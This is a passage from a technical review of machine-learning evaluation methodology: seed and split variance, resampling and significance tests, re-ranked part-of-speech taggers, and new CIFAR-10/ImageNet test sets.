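| Average of 50 runs, lead of two standard deviations | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins over 50 runs, tuning once | about 5% | about 30% |

With full tuning on every split, the share-of-wins rule came closer to an ideal rule that knows the true variances.

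The poor result for the average comes entirely from its threshold. If σ is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two averages of 50 independent scores has a standard error of 0.2σ, so a threshold of 2σ is ten standard errors. A has to win about 92% of single runs for this rule to detect the improvement half the time. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the main problem and that a t-test would adjust it to the variance, but they did not include one in their comparison. On the same 50 simulated scores, a t-test would have 80% power at a gap of 0.56σ, where A wins about 65% of single runs. Counting wins discards the size of each win, so on normally distributed scores it needs more runs than a t-test to detect a small gap.

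### The splits come from one dataset

Bouthillier and colleagues object to fixed test sets because they think pipelines should be compared on the distribution that the data came from. But they estimate the average score over all possible splits of the dataset they have. For that average, σ²/k is the correct variance, and it shrinks to zero as the number of splits, k, grows. For performance on new data from the same source, the variance has a floor that more splits don't lower.

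Suppose a network is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 and each split tests it on 10,000 images. The σ²/k formula gives the average of 50 splits a standard error of 0.04 points. But all the test images come from the same 60,000, and a score on 60,000 images has a standard error of 0.12 points on its own. If a network's success on an image does not depend on the training set, the standard error for new data is about 0.13 points, about three times the formula's figure.

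The significance test has the same problem, because the simulation drew the 50 scores independently. If the paired differences on two splits instead had a correlation of one sixth, the share of CIFAR-10 in each test part, a rule that needs 33 wins out of 50 would declare A better than an equally good B on about a fifth of datasets, and B better than A on another fifth. With independent scores, each rate is about 2%. Nadeau and Bengio measured lower correlations for paired differences between simple learners, and random initialisation lowers them further, but even at a correlation of 0.05 each rate would be about a tenth.

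Later work has corrected this. Eve and colleagues, among them Gaël Varoquaux, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, include the variance floor in their formula. In *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, Williams (2026) points to a t-test for comparisons on resampled data that allows for the correlation between splits.

### What a 75% threshold leaves out

If A and B have independent, normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and A is better by a gap Δ, then

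P(A > B) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the probability to 0.75 gives Δ = 0.6745 × √2 × σ, or about 0.95σ. The threshold thus treats a true gain of less than about one standard deviation of a single score as too small to count, however many runs confirm it.

The size of that gain in points depends on the test part and the pairing. The next table assumes 90% accuracy and ignores variation from training. In the paired columns, the two methods share their splits, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of items.

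| Test items per split | Gap at which A wins 75% of splits, independent scores | Same gap, paired scores | Chance that a half-point gain wins a split, independent | Same chance, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 points | 0.95 points | 57% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 0.64 points | 0.30 points | 70% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.29 points | 0.13 points | 88% | 99% |

A half-point gain between the same algorithms is below the threshold in the first row and well above it in the last, because P(A > B) measures a gain relative to the noise of one benchmark's splits. On small datasets, where re-drawing splits helps most, the rule excludes the small improvements that the advice is meant to detect.

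Lowering the threshold requires many more runs. The formula that gives 29 runs of each algorithm at a threshold of 0.75 gives 181 at 0.6 and more than 700 at 0.55. Bouthillier and colleagues consider thresholds below 0.6 impractical.

Other researchers use the same probability differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the probability of improvement with confidence intervals instead of a yes-or-no verdict, partly because enough data can make any trivial difference significant. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) applies a threshold of 0.70 to the chance that one algorithm beats another on a new dataset. In one set of 120 pairs, one standard procedure reported 16 differences that did not meet this threshold, and another reported 38.

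### The missing comparison with a fixed test set

None of the 2021 simulations compares a fixed test set with out-of-bootstrap splits. The simulated rules all use scores with the variance of re-drawn splits and differ only in how they turn those scores into a decision. The runs closest to a fixed test set are those that changed only the initial weights and kept one split throughout. For these runs, Bouthillier and colleagues reported the standard error of one pipeline's average score, but not how often a comparison of two pipelines on the same test items would detect a real difference.

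Pairing cancels much of the variation due to the choice of test set. The difference between two pipelines' average scores may therefore be a good estimate of their difference in accuracy on new data, even when each average is a poor estimate of that pipeline's own accuracy.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) raises a different objection. A leaderboard usually compares the best model each architecture can produce, and varying the seed generates many worse ones. For leaderboard comparisons, the paper recommends keeping the best model of each architecture and resampling the test set to see how much their scores would vary. The comparison is then between trained models, for which a fixed test set is well suited.

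### What random seeds change on a fixed test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, first released as "Calibrated Chaos", studied repeated training on an unchanged split in far more detail. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data, 60,000 times each, changing only the seed. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

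He then tested whether lucky seeds produce better networks. He split the 10,000 test images in half and took the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. The errors behaved like independent coin tosses, one for each image, with a bias that depended on how hard the image was. This coin-toss model predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

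The small excess gives an estimate of how much the networks truly differ. In symbols, if run-to-run variance on n test items is V and a share ε of runs gets item i wrong, the variance of the true error rate is

n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) × Σ ε(1 − ε)]

with the sum taken over the items. For fully trained networks, this gave a standard deviation of 0.033 points. After only four passes it was 0.52 points, so networks that had trained too briefly did differ in quality.

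Jordan also explained why the scores vary when the networks are equally good. Suppose that, among images which a share q of the networks calls "cat", a share q really are cats. Researchers have found that this property, called calibration, roughly holds. With two classes, a run then errs on such an image with probability q or 1 − q, depending on the true label. The average error is 2q(1 − q), while the variance between runs is q(1 − q) for either label. The variance is half the error, so on n test items the score varies between runs with variance of about

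error rate / (2n)

The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10. The usual binomial formula gives almost twice the variance when errors are rare, because it also includes variation from the choice of test items.

These figures reproduce the 2021 result for initial weights by a different method. At 94.42% accuracy, a fresh test set of 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Seeds account for about 42% of that variance, consistent with the finding that initialisation caused less than half as much variance as re-drawing the splits. However many seeds are averaged on one test set, a standard deviation of about 0.18 points remains, roughly the same as averaging 1.7 independent runs on fresh test sets. Bouthillier and colleagues had found a limit of about two runs.

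Much of the remaining 0.18 points may cancel in a paired comparison of close variants. Seed noise does not cancel, but it falls from 0.21 points for a single pair of runs to 0.07 points when each variant is trained ten times. A fixed test set with several seeds could therefore be quite sensitive to small differences between close variants, although the result would apply to only one training set.

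*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much the number of runs needed depends on the task. Across three architectures and three image datasets, with 50 runs each, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. Detecting a half-point gap with 80% power takes about 30 runs of each network when the standard deviation is 0.69, while at 0.13 seed noise has little effect on detecting it.

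Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that seeds hardly affect true quality: unstable fine-tuning and test sets unlike the training data. When he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase task, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Networks trained on ImageNet differed by only 0.034 points on ImageNet's validation set but by 0.257 points on a collection of sketches.

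Recent language-model work contains similar cases. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed, scored on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 items. The sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning on three separate draws of training data, with eight seeds for each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most came from the data draw and from differences between runs that neither the draw nor the seed explained.

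When a dataset is tiny, the choice of split can cause most of the variation in scores, even when a researcher believes that only the seed is changing. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), the seed also determined which of five to ten planning problems were held out. Two of the three seeds produced the same held-out problems, and their scores differed by 1.5 points. The third produced different ones, and the score changed by 11 points.

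## Small benchmarks drawn from large datasets, where the right answer is nearly known

A researcher with 300,000 labelled images can run a benchmark on 300 of them and use the rest to check how far the score is from the truth, which is impossible with only 300 images. Eve and colleagues did this with two real datasets and with simulated data, comparing re-drawn splits with a single split that has a larger test set.

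### One run of the experiment

One of the real datasets was PatchCamelyon, 294,912 small images cut from scans of lymph nodes, with labels for whether the centre contains cancer tissue. The other was Yelp Review Full, 650,000 reviews with ratings from 1 to 5. A run on PatchCamelyon with a training size of 240 had these steps:

1. Draw 300 images from a pool of 50,000. These form the study set, which is all the data that the imagined researcher has.
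2. Split the study set at random into 240 training images and 60 test images.
3. Fine-tune a network on 180 of the training images for 30 passes, and use the other 60 to pick the best of the 30 versions.
4. Score that version on the 60 test images.
5. Score it again on 244,912 images that never enter any study set. This measures its true accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.1 points.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are 20 splits.

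Each network went through 50 such runs at each training size, with a fresh study set every time. For Yelp, the reserve held 600,000 reviews and the training sizes were 1,000 and 3,000. The main simulations used a reserve of 100,000 examples and 1,000 runs, each with up to 200 splits. The test part was always 20% of the study set.

### Sample gain

The error of one split is the network's score on the test part minus its true accuracy. Averaging over 20 splits makes this error smaller, and the 50 runs show how much it still varies. Eve and colleagues also tested the network from each run's first split on larger and larger sets of unused images, to find the test set size at which this single network's error varies as little as the 20-split average. The sample gain is that size divided by the size of one test part.

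With a training size of 400, a single WideResNet101, a large convolutional network, needed about 1,110 test images to match the precision of 20 splits with 100 test images each. The sample gain is therefore 11.1. At 80% accuracy, this reduces the standard error from 4.0 points to 1.2.

The table gives the gains for accuracy on the real data and for mean squared error on the simulated data. The training size is 400 for PatchCamelyon and 1,000 elsewhere.

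| Data | Algorithm | 5 splits | 20 splits (95% interval) | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 (3.5–4.7) | 4.8 |
| Simulated | ExtraTrees (200 randomised trees) | 3.0 | 4.3 (3.6–4.9) | 4.9 |
| Simulated | Neural network, one hidden layer | 3.3 | 6.8 (6.0–7.7) | 9.9 |
| Simulated | Random features | 3.6 | 8.6 (7.3–10.2) | 14.8 |
| PatchCamelyon | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 7.8 (5.7–11.9) | |
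| PatchCamelyon | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 (5.4–12.2) | |
| PatchCamelyon | WideResNet101 | 5.3 | 11.1 (7.9–16.7) | |
| PatchCamelyon | ViT-B/16 | 5.9 | 8.6 (5.7–13.9) | |
| Yelp | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 (5.2–11.1) | |
| Yelp | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 (7.9–16.7) | |
| Yelp | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 (4.3–9.8) | |

Every gain was still rising at five splits, where ordinary five-fold cross-validation stops. The real-data figures are rough. In a check on the simulated data, nominal 95% intervals from 50 runs contained the long-run value only about 90% of the time, and the estimates tended to be 3 to 14% too high.

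The largest simulated gains also come from an easy problem, in which the outcome is an exact linear function of five inputs. A broader simulation added noise to all the outcomes and combined nine algorithms with several data sources and training sizes. Only 31 of its 243 combinations reached a gain of 7 at 20 splits, and most of those used a single decision tree.

### Why the gain can exceed five

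If the loss on an example did not depend on the training set, as Nadeau and Bengio's approximation assumes, the gain could not exceed 5, which is one over the test fraction. The gains for ridge regression and ExtraTrees, which produce nearly the same model from every split, level off just below 5.

The other algorithms exceed it because their models make different mistakes on the same example. With 500 images and 20 splits, there are 2,000 tests, so each image gets about four tests, each by a different network. If the networks always agreed, the repeat tests would add nothing and the gain at 20 splits would be about 4.2. If their errors were independent, all 2,000 tests would count and the gain would be 20. In symbols, for K splits with test fraction t,

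gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)(t × r + κ))

Here r is the correlation between two models' losses on a test example they share, and κ accounts for examples that are in one split's test set and another's training set. If κ is zero, WideResNet101's gain of 11.1 implies r is about 0.21. Across the PatchCamelyon networks at three training sizes, direct measurements of t × r for accuracy ranged from 0.028 to 0.096, which puts r between 0.14 and 0.48. Eve and colleagues call t × r the redundancy and use it to decide when to stop splitting.

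This fits Jordan's finding that a network's error on a hard image behaves like a coin toss. Averaging over new training sets and new random choices removes that part of the noise, but the difficulty of the particular 500 images still affects the result.

Tuning inside each split can make the models more varied. Grid search raised the simulated neural network's gain at 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2 because it chose different architectures on different splits. For ExtraTrees, it chose nearly the same settings every time, and the gain stayed at about 4.

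The term κ matters most when data are very scarce. With 5 to 10 training examples, the simulated gains at 20 splits were only 2.2 to 4.0, because each example tested in one split strongly influences the models trained in other splits.

### Twenty fits on one split or on twenty

Training on twenty splits takes twenty times as much computation as training once on one split, so it is fairer to compare it with the common practice of training 20 times on one split with different seeds. Eve and colleagues compared the two on simulated data with 100 training examples, over 1,000 runs. Re-drawing the split reduced the standard deviation of the averaged error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every algorithm.

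| Algorithm | Share of evaluation noise that changes from fit to fit on one split | Sample gain, 20 fits on one split | Sample gain, 20 re-drawn splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| ExtraTrees | 1% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Random features | 65% | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Repeated fits on one split average out only the noise in the second column. For random features, 35% of the noise comes from which examples are in the test part, so the gain can't exceed about 2.9, however many seeds are used.

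When two methods share a fixed test split, some of the noise that seeds cannot remove cancels out of the difference between their scores. This experiment scored only one algorithm, so it does not measure how much. The fixed split also had only 25 examples, taken from the same small study set. A benchmark with a separate test set of many thousands of examples would lose far less by keeping it fixed.

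Repeated five-fold cross-validation did about as well as repeated random splits on PatchCamelyon once both had 20 fits. At five fits, cross-validation had the larger gain for DenseNet121 (6.3 against 3.5), as the theory of disjoint folds predicts.

### The right order without a significant result

Eve and colleagues compared three convolutional networks in pairs at five training sizes. To find the true order of each pair, they averaged the reserve-set accuracy of all 1,000 models each network produced at that size. A paired t-test across the 50 runs showed a statistically significant difference in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

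They then asked what a researcher with a single study set would have concluded. With 240 training images, MobileNetV2 was truly 0.9 points more accurate than DenseNet121. The average over 20 splits put MobileNetV2 ahead in 82% of the 50 runs (95% interval about 69% to 90%). A single split did so in 46%, no better than guessing. The rate can fall below 50% because some splits of 60 test images end in a tie, which does not count as the right order.

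The corrected resampled t-test on the same 20 splits showed a significant difference in none of the 50 runs, compared with one run when it used five splits.

| Training size | Better network, worse network | True gap (points) | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | DenseNet, MobileNet | 2.6 | 38% | 56% | 0% |
| 24 | DenseNet, WideResNet | 4.4 | 44% | 74% | 0% |
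| 24 | MobileNet, WideResNet | 1.8 | 50% | 56% | 0% |
| 80 | DenseNet, MobileNet | 0.8 | 56% | 60% | 0% |
| 80 | DenseNet, WideResNet | 6.7 | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| 80 | MobileNet, WideResNet | 5.9 | 64% | 96% | 0% |
| 240 | MobileNet, DenseNet | 0.9 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| 240 | DenseNet, WideResNet | 2.5 | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| 240 | MobileNet, WideResNet | 3.4 | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | MobileNet, DenseNet | 0.3 | 46% | 70% | 0% |
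| 400 | DenseNet, WideResNet | 3.6 | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| 400 | MobileNet, WideResNet | 3.9 | 78% | 100% | 10% |
| 640 | MobileNet, DenseNet | 0.06 (not a real difference) | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| 640 | DenseNet, WideResNet | 4.0 | 76% | 100% | 32% |
| 640 | MobileNet, WideResNet | 4.0 | 74% | 100% | 26% |

Nine of the 14 real differences never reached significance at 20 splits. In four rows of the table, 20 splits gave the right order every time, but the test detected the difference in at most a tenth of runs.

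Eve and colleagues attribute this to the correction, whose variance multiplier stays above 0.25 here however many splits are used. With 20 splits, a gap must be about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the split differences to be significant. When each network is about 80% accurate, it is plausible that exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the images. In that case, the standard deviation with 60 test images is about 5.8 points, so the required gap is 6.6 points. With 160 test images the required gap is about 4 points, which is why the test starts to detect the 4-point gaps at the largest training size.

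When the researchers compared a network with itself, the test reported a difference in fewer than 3% of runs on average, below its 5% target for false positives.

A less cautious test would help with the larger gaps but not with the 0.9-point one. The true average gap between the two networks' 20 models had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across study sets. Even with unlimited test images and a known standard error, a test on one study set would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. The better network would still come out ahead about 90% of the time, because that only requires a gap above zero, while significance requires one of nearly two standard errors.

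Other ways to compute the uncertainty may be more efficient. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 kinds of confidence interval for a single method's error, using seven algorithms and 19 tabular problems. They report that the interval of Bayle and colleagues performed very well. With all 300 images and the same assumption about disagreement, that interval would need an observed gap of about 5.1 points to detect a difference between two networks, which is better than 6.6 but still far above 0.9.

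Extra splits can help more with ranking than with scoring. In another simulation, Eve and colleagues compared ExtraTrees models with 2, 20 and 200 trees, where more trees are always better. They measured how much data a researcher needs to rank all three correctly 95% of the time. With 10 splits, the study set could be about 11 times smaller than with one split, and with 100 splits, about 92 times smaller. The saving grew almost in proportion to the number of splits, as it would if the differences between models on separate splits were nearly independent. Much of the noise in this comparison probably comes from the random construction of the trees, which is redone in every fit, so other pairs of methods may gain less from extra splits.

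### Rankings that depend on failed runs or training size

On Yelp with 3,000 training reviews, BERT was 0.56 points more accurate than XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model pre-trained on many languages, when averaged over all the trained models. But XLM-RoBERTa came out ahead in roughly 70 to 85% of runs that used a single split. Its average was lower because some of its training runs failed badly.

A single split correctly put BERT ahead in 24% of runs. Adding test data lowered this to 18% or less, because the extra items only give a more precise measure of XLM-RoBERTa's lead on that particular split. Averaging over 20 splits, which includes some of the failures, put BERT ahead in 56% of runs. This is a statistically significant improvement over one split (p = 0.0025), but it is still close to the 50% expected by chance.

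BERT is the better choice for someone who trains once without checking the result, but XLM-RoBERTa is better for someone who can spot a failed run and repeat it. The rule that Bouthillier and colleagues proposed would also tend to favour XLM-RoBERTa here, because it counts how often one algorithm beats another and ignores the margin.

DenseNet121 was better than MobileNetV2 with 24 or 80 training images, but MobileNetV2 was better with 240 or 400, and the two were about equal at 640. A researcher who trained on 80% of 300 images would be comparing the networks at 240, where MobileNetV2 leads. Out-of-bootstrap samples from the same 300 images behave like training sets of about 150, between the sizes where each network leads, so that design could favour either one.

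### What sample gain leaves out

Sample gain subtracts each model's true accuracy from its test score, so it measures only evaluation noise. It leaves out how much true accuracy varies from one trained model to the next, which a claim about a learning algorithm has to include. Models trained on the same study set tend to be good or bad together. Eve and colleagues found that the covariance between the raw scores of two splits was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than the covariance between their errors. A sample gain of 11 therefore does not make the estimate of the algorithm's average performance as precise as 11 times more test data would suggest.

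Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the difference between a trained model's risk and the algorithm's average risk is negligible for learners that converge quickly as the training set grows. The difference can be substantial for flexible methods such as random forests with many inputs.

The real-data evidence also covers only two domains, with balanced classes and 50 to 100 runs per setting. The ranking experiments involve three image networks and two language models. A fourth image network, ViT-B/16, barely learned under the training settings that suited the others, and its true accuracy was between 51% and 59%. Its scores mostly followed the share of cancer images in each test part. Keeping the class proportions equal across splits halved the variance of its single-split accuracy but made little difference for the three convolutional networks.

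### Cross-validation for tuning medical image classifiers

A researcher also has to choose a validation scheme when tuning a single method. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of scoring the candidate settings:

- a fixed hold-out, with one 80/20 split for every candidate
- a reshuffled hold-out, with a new 80/20 split for each candidate, as Nagler and colleagues had proposed
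- five-fold cross-validation, with the same five folds for every candidate

The medical datasets were chest radiographs with and without pneumonia, and images of skin lesions that were either benign or (pre)malignant. Buturović drew development sets of 100 to 3,000 images from each and kept 21,348 radiographs and 2,003 lesion images for the final test. Each search tried 50 settings for a pre-trained network, then retrained it with the best one on the whole development set. Every combination had 25 runs, with five seeds on each of five development sets.

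The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The estimation error is the absolute difference between the winner's validation AUROC and the final model's test AUROC. For a ResNet-18 network, the table shows how much five-fold cross-validation reduced this error and improved the final model.

| Dataset | Development images | Reduction in error against fixed hold-out | Reduction in error against reshuffled hold-out | Gain in test AUROC against fixed hold-out |
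|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 100 | 0.116 | 0.150 | 0.051 |
| Radiographs | 300 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.012 |
| Radiographs | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Radiographs | 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Skin lesions | 100 | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.007 |
| Skin lesions | 300 | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.005 |
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| Skin lesions | 3,000 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

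A vision transformer gave similar reductions on the radiographs. The estimates favoured cross-validation over a hold-out in all 24 comparisons, and 20 remained clearly in its favour after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday images in 200 classes, all three schemes had negligible estimation error with 2,000 to 10,000 development images.

Cross-validation gave a much more accurate estimate of performance but usually led to about the same final model. The clearest exception was the radiographs with 100 or 300 images. Cross-validation also needed five times as many fits, because Buturović gave both methods the same number of candidates, not the same compute. A researcher using a hold-out could have tried 250 candidates with the same compute. The runs are not fully independent, since development sets of 3,000 radiographs from a pool of 5,336 share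 more than half their images on average.

The fixed hold-out had a lower estimation error than the reshuffled one in 11 of 12 medical settings. A likely reason is that the search keeps the highest score. With 100 radiographs, a validation set has 20 images and only about five pneumonia cases, so its score is very noisy. If 50 equally good candidates had independent errors, the best score would be about 2.2 standard deviations too high on average. When all the candidates share one validation set, they also share much of the error, so picking the highest score inflates it less.

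Reshuffling also produced no consistent improvement in the final model in Buturović's experiments, unlike in those of Nagler and colleagues.

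## Published rankings re-examined on new splits and new test sets

Another way to judge a benchmark is to take methods with a published ranking and rank them again on other data. If the order changes, either chance influenced the first ranking or the new data differ from the old in a way that affects how the methods compare. Researchers have re-ranked part-of-speech taggers, image classifiers and competition entries, and they disagree about what the changes mean.

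### Six part-of-speech taggers on 20 random splits

A part-of-speech tagger marks each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers usually compare English taggers on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled corpus. The standard split uses sections 00 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for tuning and 22 to 24, about 130,000 words, for testing. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018 whose developers had each claimed the best score at the time. Three failed to compile or run, so Gorman and Bedrick retrained the other six.

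On the standard split, the six systems ranked in the published order, and every difference between them was significant in McNemar's test. Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits with the same 80/10/10 proportions and repeated the training and the tests on each. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-positive rate among the 20 tests, so each had to pass a 0.25% threshold. They also ran the experiment on OntoNotes, where a single experienced annotator had relabelled much of the same text.

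| Newer tagger against older | Lead on the standard split, Penn Treebank (points) | Random splits with a significant lead | Lead on the standard split, OntoNotes (points) | Random splits with a significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins (2002) against TnT (2000) | 0.68 | 20 of 20 | 0.57 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS (2011) against Collins | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 0.30 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford (2011) against LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0 of 20 |
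| NLP4J (2016) against Stanford | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 0.28 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair (2018) against NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 0.48 | 20 of 20 |

Four of the five orderings held on the Penn Treebank. The exception was the Stanford tagger's published lead over LAPOS, which Gorman and Bedrick describe as "overfit to the standard split". The Stanford tagger was behind LAPOS in two of the 20 Penn Treebank splits and in 14 of the 20 OntoNotes splits.

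That may be right, but part of the result comes from the correction. At a 0.25% threshold, a gap has to be about 3.0 standard errors wide, instead of 1.96, to count as significant, so a real but tiny lead will usually miss the threshold. On the Penn Treebank the Stanford tagger fell behind only twice, which is consistent with a small true lead. On OntoNotes the standard split had not given a significant difference either (p = 0.14). It is more worrying that the size of a lead on the standard split was a poor guide to whether it would last. LAPOS's 0.08-point lead over Collins held up every time, while Stanford's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS almost never did.

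Szymański and Gorman (2020) later replaced the count of significant splits with a Bayesian model. The model uses cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the chances that one tagger beats another and that the two are practically equivalent.

### Random splits against new text

All six taggers did slightly better on random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attribute this to shuffling sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set. A random split puts sentences from such an article in both the training and test sets, so the tagger is trained on vocabulary from the same article it is tested on.

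Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that this makes random splits the wrong remedy. On seven language tasks, they compared each system's score on random splits with its score on new text of the same kind, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from the following day. They also tried two deliberately unfavourable splits, one that held out the longest sentences and one that held out the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen example, so that the test part formed a cluster away from the training text.

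Most of the figures below are error reductions, the share of a simple baseline's error that the system removes. If the system has accuracy p and the baseline has accuracy b, the error reduction is (p − b)/(1 − b). For headline writing, p and b are overlap scores instead of accuracies. The last row is a plain prediction error, where lower is better.

| Task | Random splits | Longest sentences held out | Cluster held out | New sample |
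|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word probe on BERT | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped-words probe on BERT | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

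Random splits overestimated the system's performance on new samples in all seven tasks, while clustered splits did so in only four. The mean squared distance from the new-sample results was 0.011 for clustered splits and 0.030 for random splits, but nearly all of that difference comes from the two BERT probes. On the other five tasks, the two kinds of split were about equally far off. Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets, with deliberately biased splits as a fallback.

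Inflated scores don't distort a comparison if both methods benefit equally. Søgaard and colleagues report a case where the benefit was unequal. They compared a tagger with and without a final layer that models how neighbouring labels go together. On random splits of Wall Street Journal text, the tagger scored 0.962 with the layer and 0.952 without it. On text from the Xinhua news agency, the version without the layer scored significantly higher, 0.930 to 0.927. Neither more random splits nor a larger test set from the Wall Street Journal could have revealed this reversal. But Xinhua is only one new source, and the ranking might reverse again on a third.

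Researchers who use unfavourable splits also have to choose how to build them. *Splytters* (2026) is a Python library with 31 ways of building non-random splits. On a toy dataset, a classifier that scores 98% on a random split scores between 59% and 91% on five of the hard splits, so the choice of split can change the score considerably. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, advises choosing the split according to the purpose of the evaluation, since no single choice is right.

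### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images rather than re-splitting the existing data. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same collection as the original dataset and matched the original's mix of search keywords. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr and had crowd workers check the labels, as the original builders had done. They ran no classifier on the new images until the sets were finished.

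Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order, however, barely changed. Of the 32 highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models, none moved by more than four places. A straight line predicts the new score well from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points (ImageNet)

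A half-point gain on the old test sets corresponds to a gain of about 0.85 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 0.55 on the new ImageNet images.

This describes the trend across models whose accuracies span tens of points, but it doesn't show whether any particular half-point lead is real. The CIFAR-10 models in seventh to tenth place were within 0.2 points of each other on the old test set, and on the new one they came ninth, tenth, eighth and seventh. On ImageNet, the first and fourth models were 0.4 points apart on the old test set and both scored 72.2% on the new one. With only 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, such changes are about what chance would produce.

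A 95% interval on 2,000 images extends at most about 2.2 points either side of the score, so chance does not explain drops of 8 points. Recht and colleagues considered whether researchers had tuned their methods to the old test images over the years, or whether the new images were harder. Tuning should have inflated the newest models' scores most, so their lead should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew.

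Harder images would lower every score and leave the order alone, as a small model shows. Give each image a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and give each classifier a skill s. If a classifier gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution as before, its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy, but the more skilful classifier still scores higher. The accuracies of good models also spread further apart, because they are no longer crowded together near 100%. Recht and colleagues present this as a possible explanation and do not claim it is the cause.

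They also re-drew the CIFAR-10 splits. They divided the 50,000 training images into five parts, held out each in turn, and trained three networks on the other four parts plus the old test set.

| Network | Old test set | Five re-drawn splits | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 93.5–94.0% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 96.0–96.5% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 97.2–97.4% | 93.0% |

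The networks scored slightly better on re-drawn splits than on the old test images, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average. If years of tuning had fitted them to the old images, they would have scored worse on the re-drawn splits, so this is good evidence that reuse had done little damage. The same table is also evidence that re-drawing splits does not show how a method performs on new data. Accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points on new data, but none of the five splits showed this drop because all five came from the same 60,000 images.

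Much of the ImageNet drop later turned out to come from how Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of the images. They matched on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked an image as an example of its class, and estimated it from about ten workers per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that these estimates are noisy, so some of the many doubtful images on Flickr reach a high frequency by luck and enter the new test set as if they were clear. They asked 40 workers about each image and found an average frequency of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

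### Public and private scores on Kaggle

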